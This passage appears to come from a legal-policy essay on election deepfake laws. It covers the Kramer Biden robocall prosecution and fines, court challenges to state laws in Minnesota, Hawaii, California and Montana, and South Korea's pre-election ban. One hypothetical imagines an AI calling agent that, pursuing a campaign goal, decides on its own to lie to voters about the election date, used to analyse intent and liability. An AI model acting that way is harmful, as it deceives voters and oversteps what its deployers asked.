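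On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but juries don't give reasons, and this one could have acquitted for several. Jurors may have doubted that Kramer wanted to deter voters, or thought that "save your vote" was an opinion about tactics, or that the primary didn't count. On impersonation, the defence argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

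The jury also acquitted Kramer of impersonation, which did not require the purpose that the suppression charges did. Something other than doubt about his purpose therefore probably decided the impersonation counts, and it may have affected the suppression counts as well.

### The federal fine and the lawsuit

The FCC used the Truth in Caller ID Act against Kramer. The Act prohibits knowingly causing the display of misleading caller information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Displaying a false number is illegal only with that intent, so a doctor who phones patients from home but shows the surgery's number is within the law. The fake voice was not an element of the violation, but the FCC treated it as evidence of Kramer's intent.

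To find an intent to defraud, the FCC applied the traditional elements of fraud except the last, that someone relied on the false statement. It looked for a speaker who had knowingly made a false statement about something important in order to deceive. In the FCC's view, the cloned voice, the suggestion that voting in January would use up a vote in November, and the instruction to call Sullivan's number to leave the calling list each met this test.

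It also found an intent to cause harm, both to voters and to Sullivan herself. Sullivan had spent the evening fielding calls from confused strangers, and Kramer admitted that he expected people to ring the number. This finding doesn't depend on what he thought about the primary, and it would matter little if he really had wanted to warn the public, because he planned to use Sullivan's phone to do it. When a statute lists alternative intentions, the enforcer can succeed by proving any one of them.

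The FCC started at $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious, and applied it to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total fine of $6 million. Kramer did not contest it.

Kramer hasn't paid the FCC fine either, as far as public reports show. He told the Associated Press during his trial that he wouldn't, and he was still refusing according to a February 2026 update to Werner (2024), *Individual Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, a company blog post. The FCC's order can't force him to pay by itself. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided in June 2026, phone companies argued that FCC fines violate the right to a jury trial. They lost 8–1. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the fines were upheld because nobody has to pay one until the Justice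 Department sues and wins, and the defendant in that suit can have a jury consider the facts afresh. The government has five years from the date of the order to sue but does not have to, according to the copy of the opinion at 600 Camp (2026), a legal blog. For Kramer, the deadline falls in September 2029. If the government sues him, a second jury would have to decide what he intended.

The other actions depended less on Kramer's state of mind. On 8 February 2024, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. This is a use trigger because the caller's aims are irrelevant. Kramer's message was a recording, so the Act would have covered it anyway, and the ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations. The rule was still in force before the 2026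 midterms. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) describes a petition by the conservative group Club for Growth to make such calls to mobile phones without consent, and quotes an FCC spokesperson as saying there were "zero plans" to act on it.

The FCC also pursued Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the phone network. Carriers rate how sure they are that a caller is entitled to use the number displayed, and Lingo gave these calls the highest rating. The FCC (2024) accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to know its customers. The FCC did not have to show that anyone at Lingo wanted to mislead voters. It proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million and promised stricter checks.

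Finally, the League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued Kramer and the companies in federal court. Two of the companies, Voice Broadcasting and its affiliate Life Corporation, agreed to a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League. Kramer never appeared, and in late 2025 the judge entered a default judgment against him. The Center Square reports that he must pay $7,500 to each of the three voters. The judgment covers all four claims, which were brought under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall law and two state laws. It also permanently bars him from running similar campaigns.

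### Reading the results together

| Proceeding | Kramer's required state of mind | How anyone tested the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter suppression | Knowingly trying to deter people from voting | Jury trial, beyond reasonable doubt | Acquitted |
| Impersonation | Charged as knowing, with no further aim | Same trial and standard | Acquitted |
| Caller ID fine | Knowing, with intent to defraud or cause harm | FCC decided on the documents; Kramer did not contest it | $6 million, reportedly unpaid |
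| Voters' lawsuit | None for basic liability under the robocall law | No trial; Kramer never appeared | $7,500 to each of three voters |

Standards of proof can explain part of the difference. Criminal jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not. Someone who thinks it 80 percent likely that Kramer wanted to keep people from voting should acquit him in a criminal court and find against him in a civil one, so the acquittal and the fine are consistent. But the fine is weak evidence that a lower standard makes intent easy to prove, because nobody argued the other side. The default judgment is even weaker evidence, because a court generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations when the defendant doesn't answer them.

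Which intent a law requires matters more than these comparisons suggest. Kramer's demonstration could work only if people believed they were hearing Biden. By explaining the call as a demonstration, he comes close to admitting an intent to deceive, however public-spirited his motive, but the same explanation is a defence under a law that requires an intent to deter voting. A legislature that wants to punish fakes like this one could require an intent to deceive voters about who is speaking and let courts consider the defendant's ultimate aim at sentencing.

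A second New Hampshire acquittal shows how proof can fail for reasons unrelated to intent. In 2025 the state began to enforce a new felony, fraudulent use of deepfakes (New Hampshire General Court, *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*). The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the first defendant, Jaxen Cole, was indicted on charges of making and distributing a fake recording of a local police officer's voice. A jury acquitted him in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the case mainly as a sign of how hard it is to prove that AI generated a recording. If that was the obstacle, removing intent from the offence would not have helped, and a labelling rule would face the same difficulty.

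### Pretexts, parody and missing records

The easiest way to evade an intent trigger is to have an innocent explanation ready. Claiming to warn or educate the public works well because a sincere demonstration and a malicious fake can be identical. Courts can look at whether the person behaved like an educator. Someone sincerely testing the public's defences could write down the plan beforehand, tell a lawyer or a journalist, and reveal the fake before anyone voted. Kramer did not come forward until long after the polls had closed. But a better-prepared deceiver could take some of these steps as cover.

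Parody claims are harder to deal with because many are genuine. In November 2026 a Colorado hearing officer dismissed a state senator's complaint about an AI-generated video that showed her as a grocery cashier, finding that the video was protected parody and satire (Focal News, *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute*, 2026). Nothing suggests that the parody label was a pretext. To catch pretexts, a court can ask whether a reasonable viewer would recognise the joke, rather than whether the maker says it was one. This objective test makes false claims of parody less useful, but it creates some risk for satirists whose humour is subtle.

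People can also avoid creating evidence. Kramer failed to hide his part because other people kept records. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo, which named Life Corporation, which named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. The companies and the magician then handed over emails and texts showing what he had asked for. Someone who clones a voice on their own laptop and posts the result from a throwaway account doesn't need to hire a magician or a calling firm that could later hand over such messages. Intent rules may become harder to enforce as the tools get easier to use, unless phone companies, platforms or AI providers have to keep records that investigators can obtain.

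### When no human meant the result

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that an AI program can do things that would be unlawful if a person did them on purpose, although the program has no intentions of the kind the law recognises. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Yavar Bathaee (2018) argues that the developer and the user may have no such intentions either. If they cannot tell how the system reaches its decisions, they may not have foreseen what it did, and investigators may find no reasoning to examine.

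Suppose a campaign gives an AI calling agent a list of voters and one goal, to improve its candidate's margin. The agent finds that telling the other side's supporters the wrong election date makes them less likely to vote, and starts doing so. Nobody at the campaign asked for this or knew about it, so under New Hampshire's suppression law, no person has knowingly attempted to deter anyone from voting. The agent itself arguably attempted it, since it chose the lie because the lie worked, but the state cannot jail a program, and a voter who missed the election cannot collect damages from one.

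One reply is to attribute the agent's conduct to whoever deployed it. New Hampshire holds people accountable when they cause an "innocent or irresponsible person" to commit an offence for them. A court might extend that rule to software, or more simply treat the agent as a tool, as it would a recording. Either way, the deployer must still have the mental state that the offence requires. This approach would cover a campaign manager who wanted the agent to lie and let it do so, but not one who had no idea it was lying.

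Ayres and Balkin go further and argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one, and that the law should apply objective standards to the people and companies responsible for AI. A court would compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In the example, a reasonable campaign would have tested the agent, stopped it from improvising about dates and polling places, and read a sample of its conversations. Nobody would have to prove what anyone intended. The FCC's complaint against Lingo worked in much the same way. But an objective standard also covers people who meant well and made a mistake, which is normal in a claim for damages but much harder to justify when the penalty is prison.

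Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts would keep the usual tests of intent where people supervise a system closely or can understand its decisions. The more autonomous and opaque the system, the more courts would look at whether someone was careless in deploying it. This avoids imposing strict liability on everyone, but courts would need a way to measure opacity, and a company could have its own reasons for building a system that nobody can inspect.

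A rule could instead require recklessness, which falls between intent and carelessness. If the campaign had found false election dates in testing and launched the agent anyway, that would be strong evidence of recklessness, even if everyone involved hoped the problem would go away. The suppression law requires knowledge, so the legislature would have to amend it to cover this case.

It is hard to decide how specific the awareness has to be. Everyone who deploys an AI agent knows that such systems sometimes produce false statements, so almost every deployer could be reckless if that general knowledge were enough. A rule that required the campaign to foresee the particular lie would cover hardly any deployers, and campaigns that ran no tests would be the safest from liability. Ramakrishnan identified the same incentive not to test for developers under tort law. A separate duty to test would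 remove most of the advantage of not testing, and the results would show what the deployer knew.

### Whom intent rules spare

An intent trigger can separate honest from dishonest users of the same general-purpose tool. A voice-cloning program like the one the magician used can also narrate an audiobook or let a candidate deliver one speech in several languages. In the robocall scheme, the trigger distinguishes Kramer from the magician, who by Kramer's account did not know how Kramer planned to use the recording. It also protects the newsrooms that replayed the fake to warn their audiences. A flat ban on distributing deepfakes would apply to them unless it included an exception.

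Unlike intent triggers, use triggers don't separate deceptive uses from harmless ones. If the person called has not consented, the robocall law applies both to a call that misleads voters with a clone of the president's voice and to a call that gives the correct address of a polling station in a candidate's own cloned voice. That may be a reasonable trade-off for fewer unwanted calls.

Intent rules protect honest people only if they require an intention that honest people lack. Requiring an intent to influence the election does not protect them, because a candidate's supporter who reposts a fake to expose it has that intent too. Requiring an intent to deceive protects such people much better, but they can still face an investigation, a search of their messages and a trial before a jury accepts that their purpose was innocent.

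## Election deepfake laws in American courts

Most state laws on election deepfakes combine intent with other conditions, such as how realistic the fake is and how close the election is. They apply only when a case meets all of these conditions.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) lists 26 state laws on AI in elections that took this or a similar approach between 2019 and 2025. It classes the Texas and Minnesota laws as prohibitions and the other 24 as disclosure laws, which require a label. Eleven laws use a 90-day period and ten have no time limit. Texas has the shortest period, at 30 days.

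The two classes overlap more than the count suggests. Hawaii's law, classed as a disclosure law, made it a crime to distribute certain deepfakes but exempted those with a label. California's Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839), in the same class, let satirists, broadcasters and candidates faking themselves use a label, but banned realistic fakes by most other people even with a label. The table compares these two laws with Minnesota's.

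| Element | Minnesota | Hawaii (Act 191) | California (AB 2839) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | A reasonable person would believe it | A reasonable viewer or listener would believe it | It would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person |
| Period | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting has begun | February of an election year until the general election | 120 days before an election to 60 days after |
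| State of mind or risk | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Reckless disregard of a risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate, or to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome |
| Label | No exemption in the text | Exempts anyone whose label meets the format rules | Exempts only some speakers |
| Private parties who can sue | The person depicted, and candidates it injures or is likely to injure | The same people, and groups representing voters | Anyone who receives it |

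Each element narrows the law, but it also adds something an enforcer must prove and gives deceivers another way to avoid liability. For example, a fake released a day before the period the law covers is lawful, however harmful it is.

### Strict scrutiny

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny under the First Amendment to content-based laws, which are laws that apply because of what someone says, including the topic. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it, a requirement known as narrow tailoring. This makes content-based laws much harder to defend than other speech laws. Election deepfake laws are almost certainly content-based, because they cover fakes of candidates but not, for example, of film stars.

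A state can avoid this test if the speech belongs to one of a few categories that the Constitution has traditionally left unprotected, such as defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation) and fraud (a lie that harms someone who relies on it). In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about having a military medal, the Supreme Court refused to treat speech as unprotected just because it is false.

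Challengers can attack a law as applied to their own speech or "facially", meaning as a whole. The plaintiffs in Hawaii and California did both.

### Minnesota: a late request

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a spoof advert for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, an AI clone of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody and as containing sounds or visuals that were digitally generated or significantly edited. Elon Musk shared it on X without either label. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, then reshared Musk's post, also without a label.

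Kohls and Franson sued to block Minnesota's law and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of the injunction on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of the opinion.

Kohls failed because he lacked standing, the real personal stake that federal courts require before hearing a case. Minnesota defines a deepfake as something a reasonable person would believe, and the court held that his video did not meet that definition because he had labeled it a parody. He also argued that the law would cost him income by deterring others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence that it had deterred anyone, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

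Franson did have standing, because the law arguably covered her unlabelled post. She lost because she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. She replied that the legislature had amended the law in 2024, but the court said the amendments changed only the timing and penalties. In fact they also added the recklessness test, but that narrowed the law, so it could hardly have created a new threat to her.

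The judges declined to give "guidance" on whether the law is constitutional, and no court has upheld it on the merits. The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the appeal, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The case is now on hold while the court considers whether to coordinate it with a similar suit filed in 2025 by X's owner, X Corp.

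Minnesota submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a professor, to show that free debate could not counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had made up, and the trial judge excluded the whole document. If the case reaches strict scrutiny, the state will need other evidence that debate cannot counteract deepfakes.

### Hawaii: recklessness about a risk

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited distributing a realistic fake "in reckless disregard of the risk" that it would harm a candidate's reputation or prospects or change how people voted, even if the distributor did not intend those effects. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour.

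The challengers were the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels". She told the court that she would intend to persuade people not to vote for Green, or would recklessly disregard the risk of doing so, which most people who criticise a candidate before an election could also say.

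On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently barred the state from enforcing Act 191 (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Hawaii had conceded that the law depended on subject matter. Park held that the state could not rely on the old exceptions for defamation and fraud, because they typically require actual or tangible harm, whereas Act 191 required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk. Courts do presume harm in some defamation cases, but those cases concern a particular person's reputation, while Act 191 also covered the risk of changing votes, which is the purpose of political speech.

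Under strict scrutiny, Park accepted that Hawaii has a compelling interest in honest elections. The state lost on whether gentler measures would work. She named three:

- **Counter speech**, meaning corrections by officials, fact-checkers or other users. The state's expert said that deepfakes are realistic, stick in the memory and spread too fast for this. The plaintiffs' expert replied that people say the same of written misinformation, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced its spread.
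- **Education.** The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban.
- **Existing law.** Hawaii already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state offered no evidence that this law and others were inadequate, and it conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would also be defamation.

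The finding on existing law is the hardest to dispute, while the one on counter speech is weaker. Park decided the case by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial for cases with no genuine dispute about important facts. She wrote in her order that a court does not weigh the evidence at this stage, yet she found counter speech viable "despite the competing evidence". A trial might have tested the two experts properly.

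Park also held that the law was overbroad and vague. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer admitted that it extended to a private message seen by one person. Park rejected Hawaii's argument that the recklessness requirement limited the law. She thought the requirement added to the problem, because speakers had to guess how much risk was too much and officials could then apply their own judgment. She expected enforcement to fall mostly on criticism, because candidates have no reason to complain about fakes that win them votes.

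The law failed in court even though it gave people the option of adding a label. On a video, the label had to stay up throughout, in letters as large as the largest text on screen. Anyone who altered an existing clip also had to cite the original. Adding such a notice to satire changes its message.

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an "overly broad" law. Hawaii did not appeal. It settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, later updated) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

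### California: two laws that failed for different reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the Harris video by writing that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". On 17 September 2024 he signed AB 2839, which applied to people who post or repost deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms.

California's AB 2839 failed on free speech grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, a defect that Hawaii's law did not have on its face. AB 2839 penalised fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one. For example, it would have allowed a fake clip of a candidate rescuing a child from a fire.

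The judge also objected to how many people could sue. In a defamation case, only the person whose reputation suffered can sue. Under AB 2839, any recipient could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted the content, so a candidate's supporters could have harassed critics with lawsuits.

California argued that lies "meant to deceive viewers and manipulate voters" do real harm. The judge replied that under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive and manipulate is not enough on its own. Fraud requires reliance and actual injury, and AB 2839 required neither.

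California said that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies because satire does not claim to be authentic. But people had mistaken some of them for real, and the state had earlier argued that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. The law exempted parodies that carried a label, but in many cases the label would have filled the screen. The judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

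The law was also too vague. Whether a fake "harms" a candidate depends on who watches it. A fake that shows a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, even though that video had started the case.

The injunction of 29 August 2025 stops two state officials, and those acting with them, from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs. It doesn't protect other satirists or bind the private recipients whom the law allows to sue, although any who sued would have to overcome the court's reasoning.

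AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content and provide a way to report it. The law failed because it conflicted with Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability as publishers of what their users post. The court ruled on 5 August 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). According to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X Corp., the court found that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers and permanently blocked it. An intent requirement for users would not have saved the law, because the conflict came from the duty it placed on platforms.

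California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and asked it in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. X Corp. relied on Section 230 in its March response. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, Kohls, the Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble added that the law violates the First Amendment. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with the trial judge about Section 230, it does not have to decide the First Amendment question. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) describes the answering brief as a defence of the AB 2655 ruling and mentions no argument about AB 2839.

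### Montana: an enforcer's concession

A political committee in Montana sent out mailers with AI-generated images that mocked state legislators' voting records. One image showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Candidates and their allies complained to the state under Montana's deepfake law, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The committee then sued.

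On the eve of a court hearing in August 2026, the state's campaign regulator, Chris Gallus, concluded that the mailers were satire. He told KTVQ, the local television station, that they therefore hadn't needed a disclaimer and that he planned to dismiss the complaints (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). The committee's lawyer replied that this didn't protect future mailers. In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

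Officials in Hawaii, California and Montana all argued that their laws did not cover the satire at issue. The same reading helped Minnesota when the Eighth Circuit held that a labelled parody is not a deepfake. But this reading does little to reassure a satirist if the enforcer adopts it only after being sued.

### The case for the states

The courts in Hawaii and California agreed with the states that deepfakes can confuse voters and may keep some from voting, and the California order cites the New Hampshire robocall of 2024. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* adds that AI can spread falsehoods "at scale and with unprecedented speed".

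Corrections have to be fast because an election has a fixed date. If a convincing fake appears on the Sunday before a Tuesday vote, a correction has to reach the same people within two days. Crowd-sourced notes can work on public posts, but they can't be attached to phone calls and don't help much with private messages. Teaching voters to recognise deepfakes takes years.

Remedies after the vote are even weaker. A candidate who wins a defamation case gets money but not the office, and voters deceived by the fake get nothing. Shavell's reasons for acting before harm occurs also apply here, since the person responsible may be untraceable or unable to pay damages. The courts' suggestion that candidates rely on defamation law addresses neither problem.

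This argument supports only a law aimed at the last days of a campaign. Act 191 applied for about nine months of every election year, and AB 2839 for up to 180 days around each election. A fake released in March leaves plenty of time to reply before November. Texas's 30-day period fits the argument better.

Even a restriction that applies for a short period can silence legitimate speakers. To stop a fake before the vote, a judge has to decide within days whether a clip is deceptive or satirical, probably on thin evidence. A wrong injunction blocks legitimate speech when it matters most, and that harm is as hard to repair afterwards as the harm from a fake.

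Evidence that deepfakes damage particular candidates is also limited. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see any one candidate. This finding supports the states' interest in regulating deepfakes, but it suggests that harm to a candidate's prospects is a poor trigger.

### The Harris video in four pairs of hands

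The same video can be lawful or unlawful depending on who posts it and what they add or leave out. Suppose each of these four people posts it during the period a law covers, and Harris has not consented:

1. Kohls posts it with his parody label.
2. A fan shares it without the label, assuming that everyone will get the joke.
3. A critic of Kohls shares it without the label and writes, "Look at the rubbish they are spreading about her."
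4. A fourth person cuts out the most plausible ten seconds, removes the label and calls it a leaked recording.

Under Minnesota's law, Kohls is safe because of his label. The fan is in roughly Franson's position, since he knows that the voice is fake and a prosecutor could easily argue that someone who shares mockery of a candidate during a campaign wants to hurt that candidate's chances. The fan's only real defence is that no reasonable person would believe the video. The critic also wants to influence the election, by helping Harris, and is protected only if the comment makes clear that the video is fake. The fourth person is plainly covered. Minnesota's intent element therefore hardly distinguishes among the four. Their liability depends mostly on the realism element, which is judged by the copy that viewers see and not by what the poster was thinking.

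Kohls's label did not meet AB 2839's format rules, and the California judge found that his videos would violate the law. The Eighth Circuit treated the label on one of those videos as decisive and reached the opposite conclusion under Minnesota's law. The two federal courts differed partly because Minnesota's law depends on whether a reasonable person would believe the video, label included, while California's prescribed what the label had to look like.

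A law that required an intent to deceive viewers about whether Harris had said the words would distinguish the four people much better, because Kohls, the fan and the critic lack that intent and the fourth person has it. A deceiver could still make the fan's excuse, but a prosecutor could point to followers who replied as if the video were real, and to the poster's failure to correct them.

### Would an intent element save these laws?

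Supporters of an intent element can argue that it makes a law narrow and clear enough to survive strict scrutiny, because honest speakers lack the forbidden intent and deliberate lies deserve little protection. Each step of this argument depends on which intent the law names.

Unlike a test of intent to deceive, a test of intent to influence an election covers honest speakers, because anyone who makes a campaign advert or writes a newspaper endorsement has that intent. The alternative in Minnesota's law, an intent to injure a candidate, is only slightly narrower, since even truthful attack adverts are meant to hurt a candidate's chances.

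*Alvarez* protected a man who knew he was lying, which makes it hard to argue that lies are unprotected merely because they are deliberate. The decision had no majority opinion, so its exact limits are open to argument, but later courts have read it to mean that unprotected lies usually involve specific harm to someone or a material benefit to the liar. A law that requires intent to deceive therefore includes only one element of fraud. To resemble fraud more closely, it would also have to require an actual injury, such as a voter missing the election after a fake official gave the wrong date.

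An intent requirement reduces the number of harmless posts that a law covers, which answers part of the overbreadth objection. But to prove under strict scrutiny that the law is narrowly tailored, the state must also show that counter speech, education or existing laws would be inadequate, and a defendant's state of mind has no bearing on that. A state whose law has a perfect intent element could still lose for lack of evidence about the alternatives, as Hawaii did.

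Requiring an intent to deceive should make a law less vague. Under Act 191, speakers had to predict how strangers would react to a post, which nobody can do reliably. People generally know, however, whether they are trying to fool someone, so Park's criticism of the recklessness test doesn't apply to a test of purpose. But a law that also requires a likelihood of harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" is still vague on that point.

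The rulings suggest what a safer law might look like. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California mentioned three ways to narrow AB 2839. The state could cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, cover only demonstrably false facts such as the date or place of voting, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. Adding an intent to deceive to any of these would narrow the law further. The judge did not promise that any version would survive. The version about voting procedures would also not cover the fake that worries legislators most, in which a candidate confesses to a crime.

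A law this narrow might also add little to the election fraud and defamation laws that a state like Hawaii already has. Those laws lack a quick remedy before the vote, and an intent element makes one harder to provide, because a court would have to decide what the speaker intended before it could act.

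## Use of AI as a trigger: labels and bans in elections

Under a use trigger, the court does not have to examine the speaker's state of mind, but an official still has to decide whether an advert used AI in the rule's sense, which is harder than it seems.

### What counts as using AI

In rules on political media, a bare use trigger requires only that an AI system contributed to the content and that the content belongs to the setting the rule covers, such as paid campaign adverts. Many rules on "AI adverts" also require the content to be realistic or misleading, so they are not bare use triggers, though people often describe them that way.

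The word "contributed" is difficult to apply because so many ordinary tools have AI built in. In campaign spending reports, Gueorguieva and colleagues, the University of Washington researchers who counted the state laws, found 16 candidates who had paid for Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewrites text. Drafters commonly use one of three phrases to set how much AI use triggers a rule. The table applies the ordinary meaning of each phrase to five items, though a statute's own definitions could change the answers.

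| Item | "Created in whole or in part with AI" | "Materially altered by AI" | "Generated by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet with AI spell-checking | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Real photo with AI colour correction | Covered | Covered only if the change matters | Not covered |
| AI-made stock image of a family at breakfast | Covered | Unclear, as there is no original | Covered |
| Real speech with one word changed by AI | Covered | Covered if the word matters | Arguable, as nearly all of it is real |
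| Wholly synthetic speech in a candidate's voice | Covered | Unclear, as there is no original | Covered |

"In whole or in part" is the easiest phrase to apply and by far the broadest. Read literally, it covers a photo that a candidate's phone sharpened automatically. Florida's law uses these words but narrows them by also requiring that the content appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, and that its maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue.

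A "materially altered" trigger matches the danger more closely, but it implies a comparison with an original. Under Oregon's law, for example, the test is whether the item gives a materially different impression "than a reasonable person would have from the unaltered, original version". A wholly synthetic speech has no original version. A court would probably compare it with what the candidate really said and did, but a careful drafter would specify that comparison in the law. The word "materially" also requires the official to judge how viewers would understand the item, which makes the rule somewhat slower to apply.

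The trigger "generated by AI" works well for a synthetic speech but poorly for an edited one. Someone who changes "won't" to "will" in a genuine recording has generated a fraction of a second of sound. The edited speech may be the more dangerous fake, because the rest is real and a fact-checker can confirm that the event took place.

A list of exempt tools doesn't solve the problem either. Colour correction is usually harmless, but a campaign can use it to darken an opponent's skin.

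### A label on almost any AI advert

Wisconsin's labelling law is one of the American rules closest to a bare use trigger. Gueorguieva and colleagues list it among the nine state laws, out of 26, that are not explicitly limited to deception, and it applies all year. A committee must label an advert with a synthetic narrator even if every word is true, but it need not label one just because AI corrected the script.

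A current dispute in New York shows how a rule triggered by AI use can be simpler to apply than one triggered by deception. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, ran a 43-second advert in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walk through a park and make themselves look bad. Small text identifies who paid for the advert, but nothing mentions AI. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that the state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Under a rule like Wisconsin's, the party would have to prove little more than that AI made the two figures. Gueorguieva and colleagues class New York's election law as limited to deception, so Blakeman can argue that no reasonable viewer would think the conversation was real.

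Oregon's law has the same limit. Its Secretary of State is investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in May 2026, over a series of AI videos he posted on social media. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, calls him a test case for the law, then two years old.

A trigger based only on the use of AI also covers jokes that could not fool anyone. In January 2026 Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI video, without a disclosure, that portrayed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Voters did not need a label to know the video was not real, and compulsory labels on satire raise constitutional problems in American courts.

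### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korean legislators considered a labelling rule and chose a ban instead. During the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's party made a popular series of videos in which an AI avatar of him answered questions. That June, after Yoon had become president, some of the party's local candidates used fake videos in which an avatar of him appeared to endorse them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that the National Election Commission could do little about these videos because election law had no penalty for them.

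When a parliamentary committee took up the matter in November 2023, its members leaned towards allowing AI content with a label. One member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was extensive. This helped persuade the others to support a blanket ban. The National Assembly passed the ban that December, making violations punishable by up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

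Nobody may make, edit or distribute realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election. The ban applies even if the content is true, flattering or labelled. Outside that period, the same material is lawful if it has a clear label.

Jang makes a good argument for use triggers in general. Legislators who can't agree on what deception is can ban the tool for an election season instead of defining it. The ban did not avoid the question completely, though, because someone still has to decide what is realistic and what counts as campaigning. On realism, Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reports the commission's view that an election deepfake breaks the law if there is even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding. On campaigning, the commission permits deepfakes that encourage people to vote as long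 as they don't support or oppose anyone, according to International IDEA's *Korea, Republic of*.

The number of cases has grown quickly. Before the general election of April 2024, the commission found 129 unlawful deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). It recorded 10,510 cases for the presidential election of 2025. It had made more than 10,300 deletion requests for the local elections of 3 June 2026 almost a week before the vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. These counts depend on how hard officials search as well as on how many violations occur. Since December 2025 the commission has had a 440-member team working on false information and defamation, and it uses a detection program called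 Aegis.

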